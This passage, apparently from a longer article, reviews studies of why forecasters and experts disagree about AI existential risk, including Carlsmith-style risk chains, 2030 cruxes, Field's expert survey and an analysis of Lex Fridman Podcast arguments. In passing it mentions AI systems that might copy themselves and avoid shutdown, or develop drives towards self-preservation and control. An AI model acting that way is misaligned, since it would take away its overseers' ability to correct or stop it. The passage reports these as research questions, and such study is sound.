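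The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This does not show that they disagree only about when the catastrophe will come (the distinction between dated and eventual risk), because the thousand-year question covers much broader harms than the question about 2100. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would give 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. The sceptics must therefore expect most of these harms to come later, or to stop short of an existential catastrophe, or both.

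The other main disagreements the institute found concern the later steps of Carlsmith's chain. The groups differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

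The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Progress on many AI capabilities, though often debated in public, was a weak crux. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Even one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. Capability evidence can therefore change a sceptic's risk estimate without changing the forecast that powerful AI will arrive, because it is evidence about what such a system would do.

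The project had followed a larger tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists argued about several existential risks for four months. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This counts against the idea that their fear comes from inflated expectations about AI in the next few years, but they and the less worried forecasters may still disagree about how capable AI will be in the second half of the century.

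### Why experts say they disagree

The participants in these studies had agreed to estimate the probability of unlikely catastrophes, and many already knew the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 111 people, mostly academic machine learning researchers, with some engineers and about ten safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and many doubted its capability. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it.

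Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These beliefs are mainly about what kind of thing AI is, and they bear on alignment and correction more than on timelines. But people who agreed that AGI is too far away also tended to hold several of the other beliefs, so many people doubt both that AGI is near and that it would be hard to control. A survey of this kind can't establish whether one doubt led to the other.

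People who agree that AGI is too distant to worry about may also mean something weaker than it sounds. In the same survey, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements.

The least concerned respondents also tended to know least about safety research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. The pattern could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and the sample included safety researchers who do so for a living. The correlations are modest, at −0.23 between knowing one central concept and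 thinking that the risks are overstated. Respondents' opinions hardly changed after they read a short passage about AI risk. Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, so the percentages may not represent the field.

A later study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), examined what people say about AI when they aren't asked for probabilities. It used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series. A September 2026 revision compares 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair. For each pair, it used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

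About 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Forecasts made up 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. The share for forecasts was disproportionate, since they made up only 11% of what the speakers said. In the podcast's arguments about jobs, forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements.

The 26% doesn't measure doubt about capability, because some forecasts concern other things, such as how governments will react, and some claims about cause and effect concern capability, such as whether larger language models will lead to AGI. Some of the optimism clearly does rest on doubts about capability, since ten guests argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Six of the optimistic arguments relied instead on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because people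 design it. The percentages also count how often a disagreement appears, which is weak evidence of how much a speaker's conclusion depends on it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but guests on one podcast are a narrow sample of opinion.

Yann LeCun thinks that developers can manage the dangers of AI as it gradually improves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. In the study, Koçak and colleagues found that four of the two men's other disagreements followed from one about pace, which was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If the two men estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps, much of their disagreement about pace would probably appear in their estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment.
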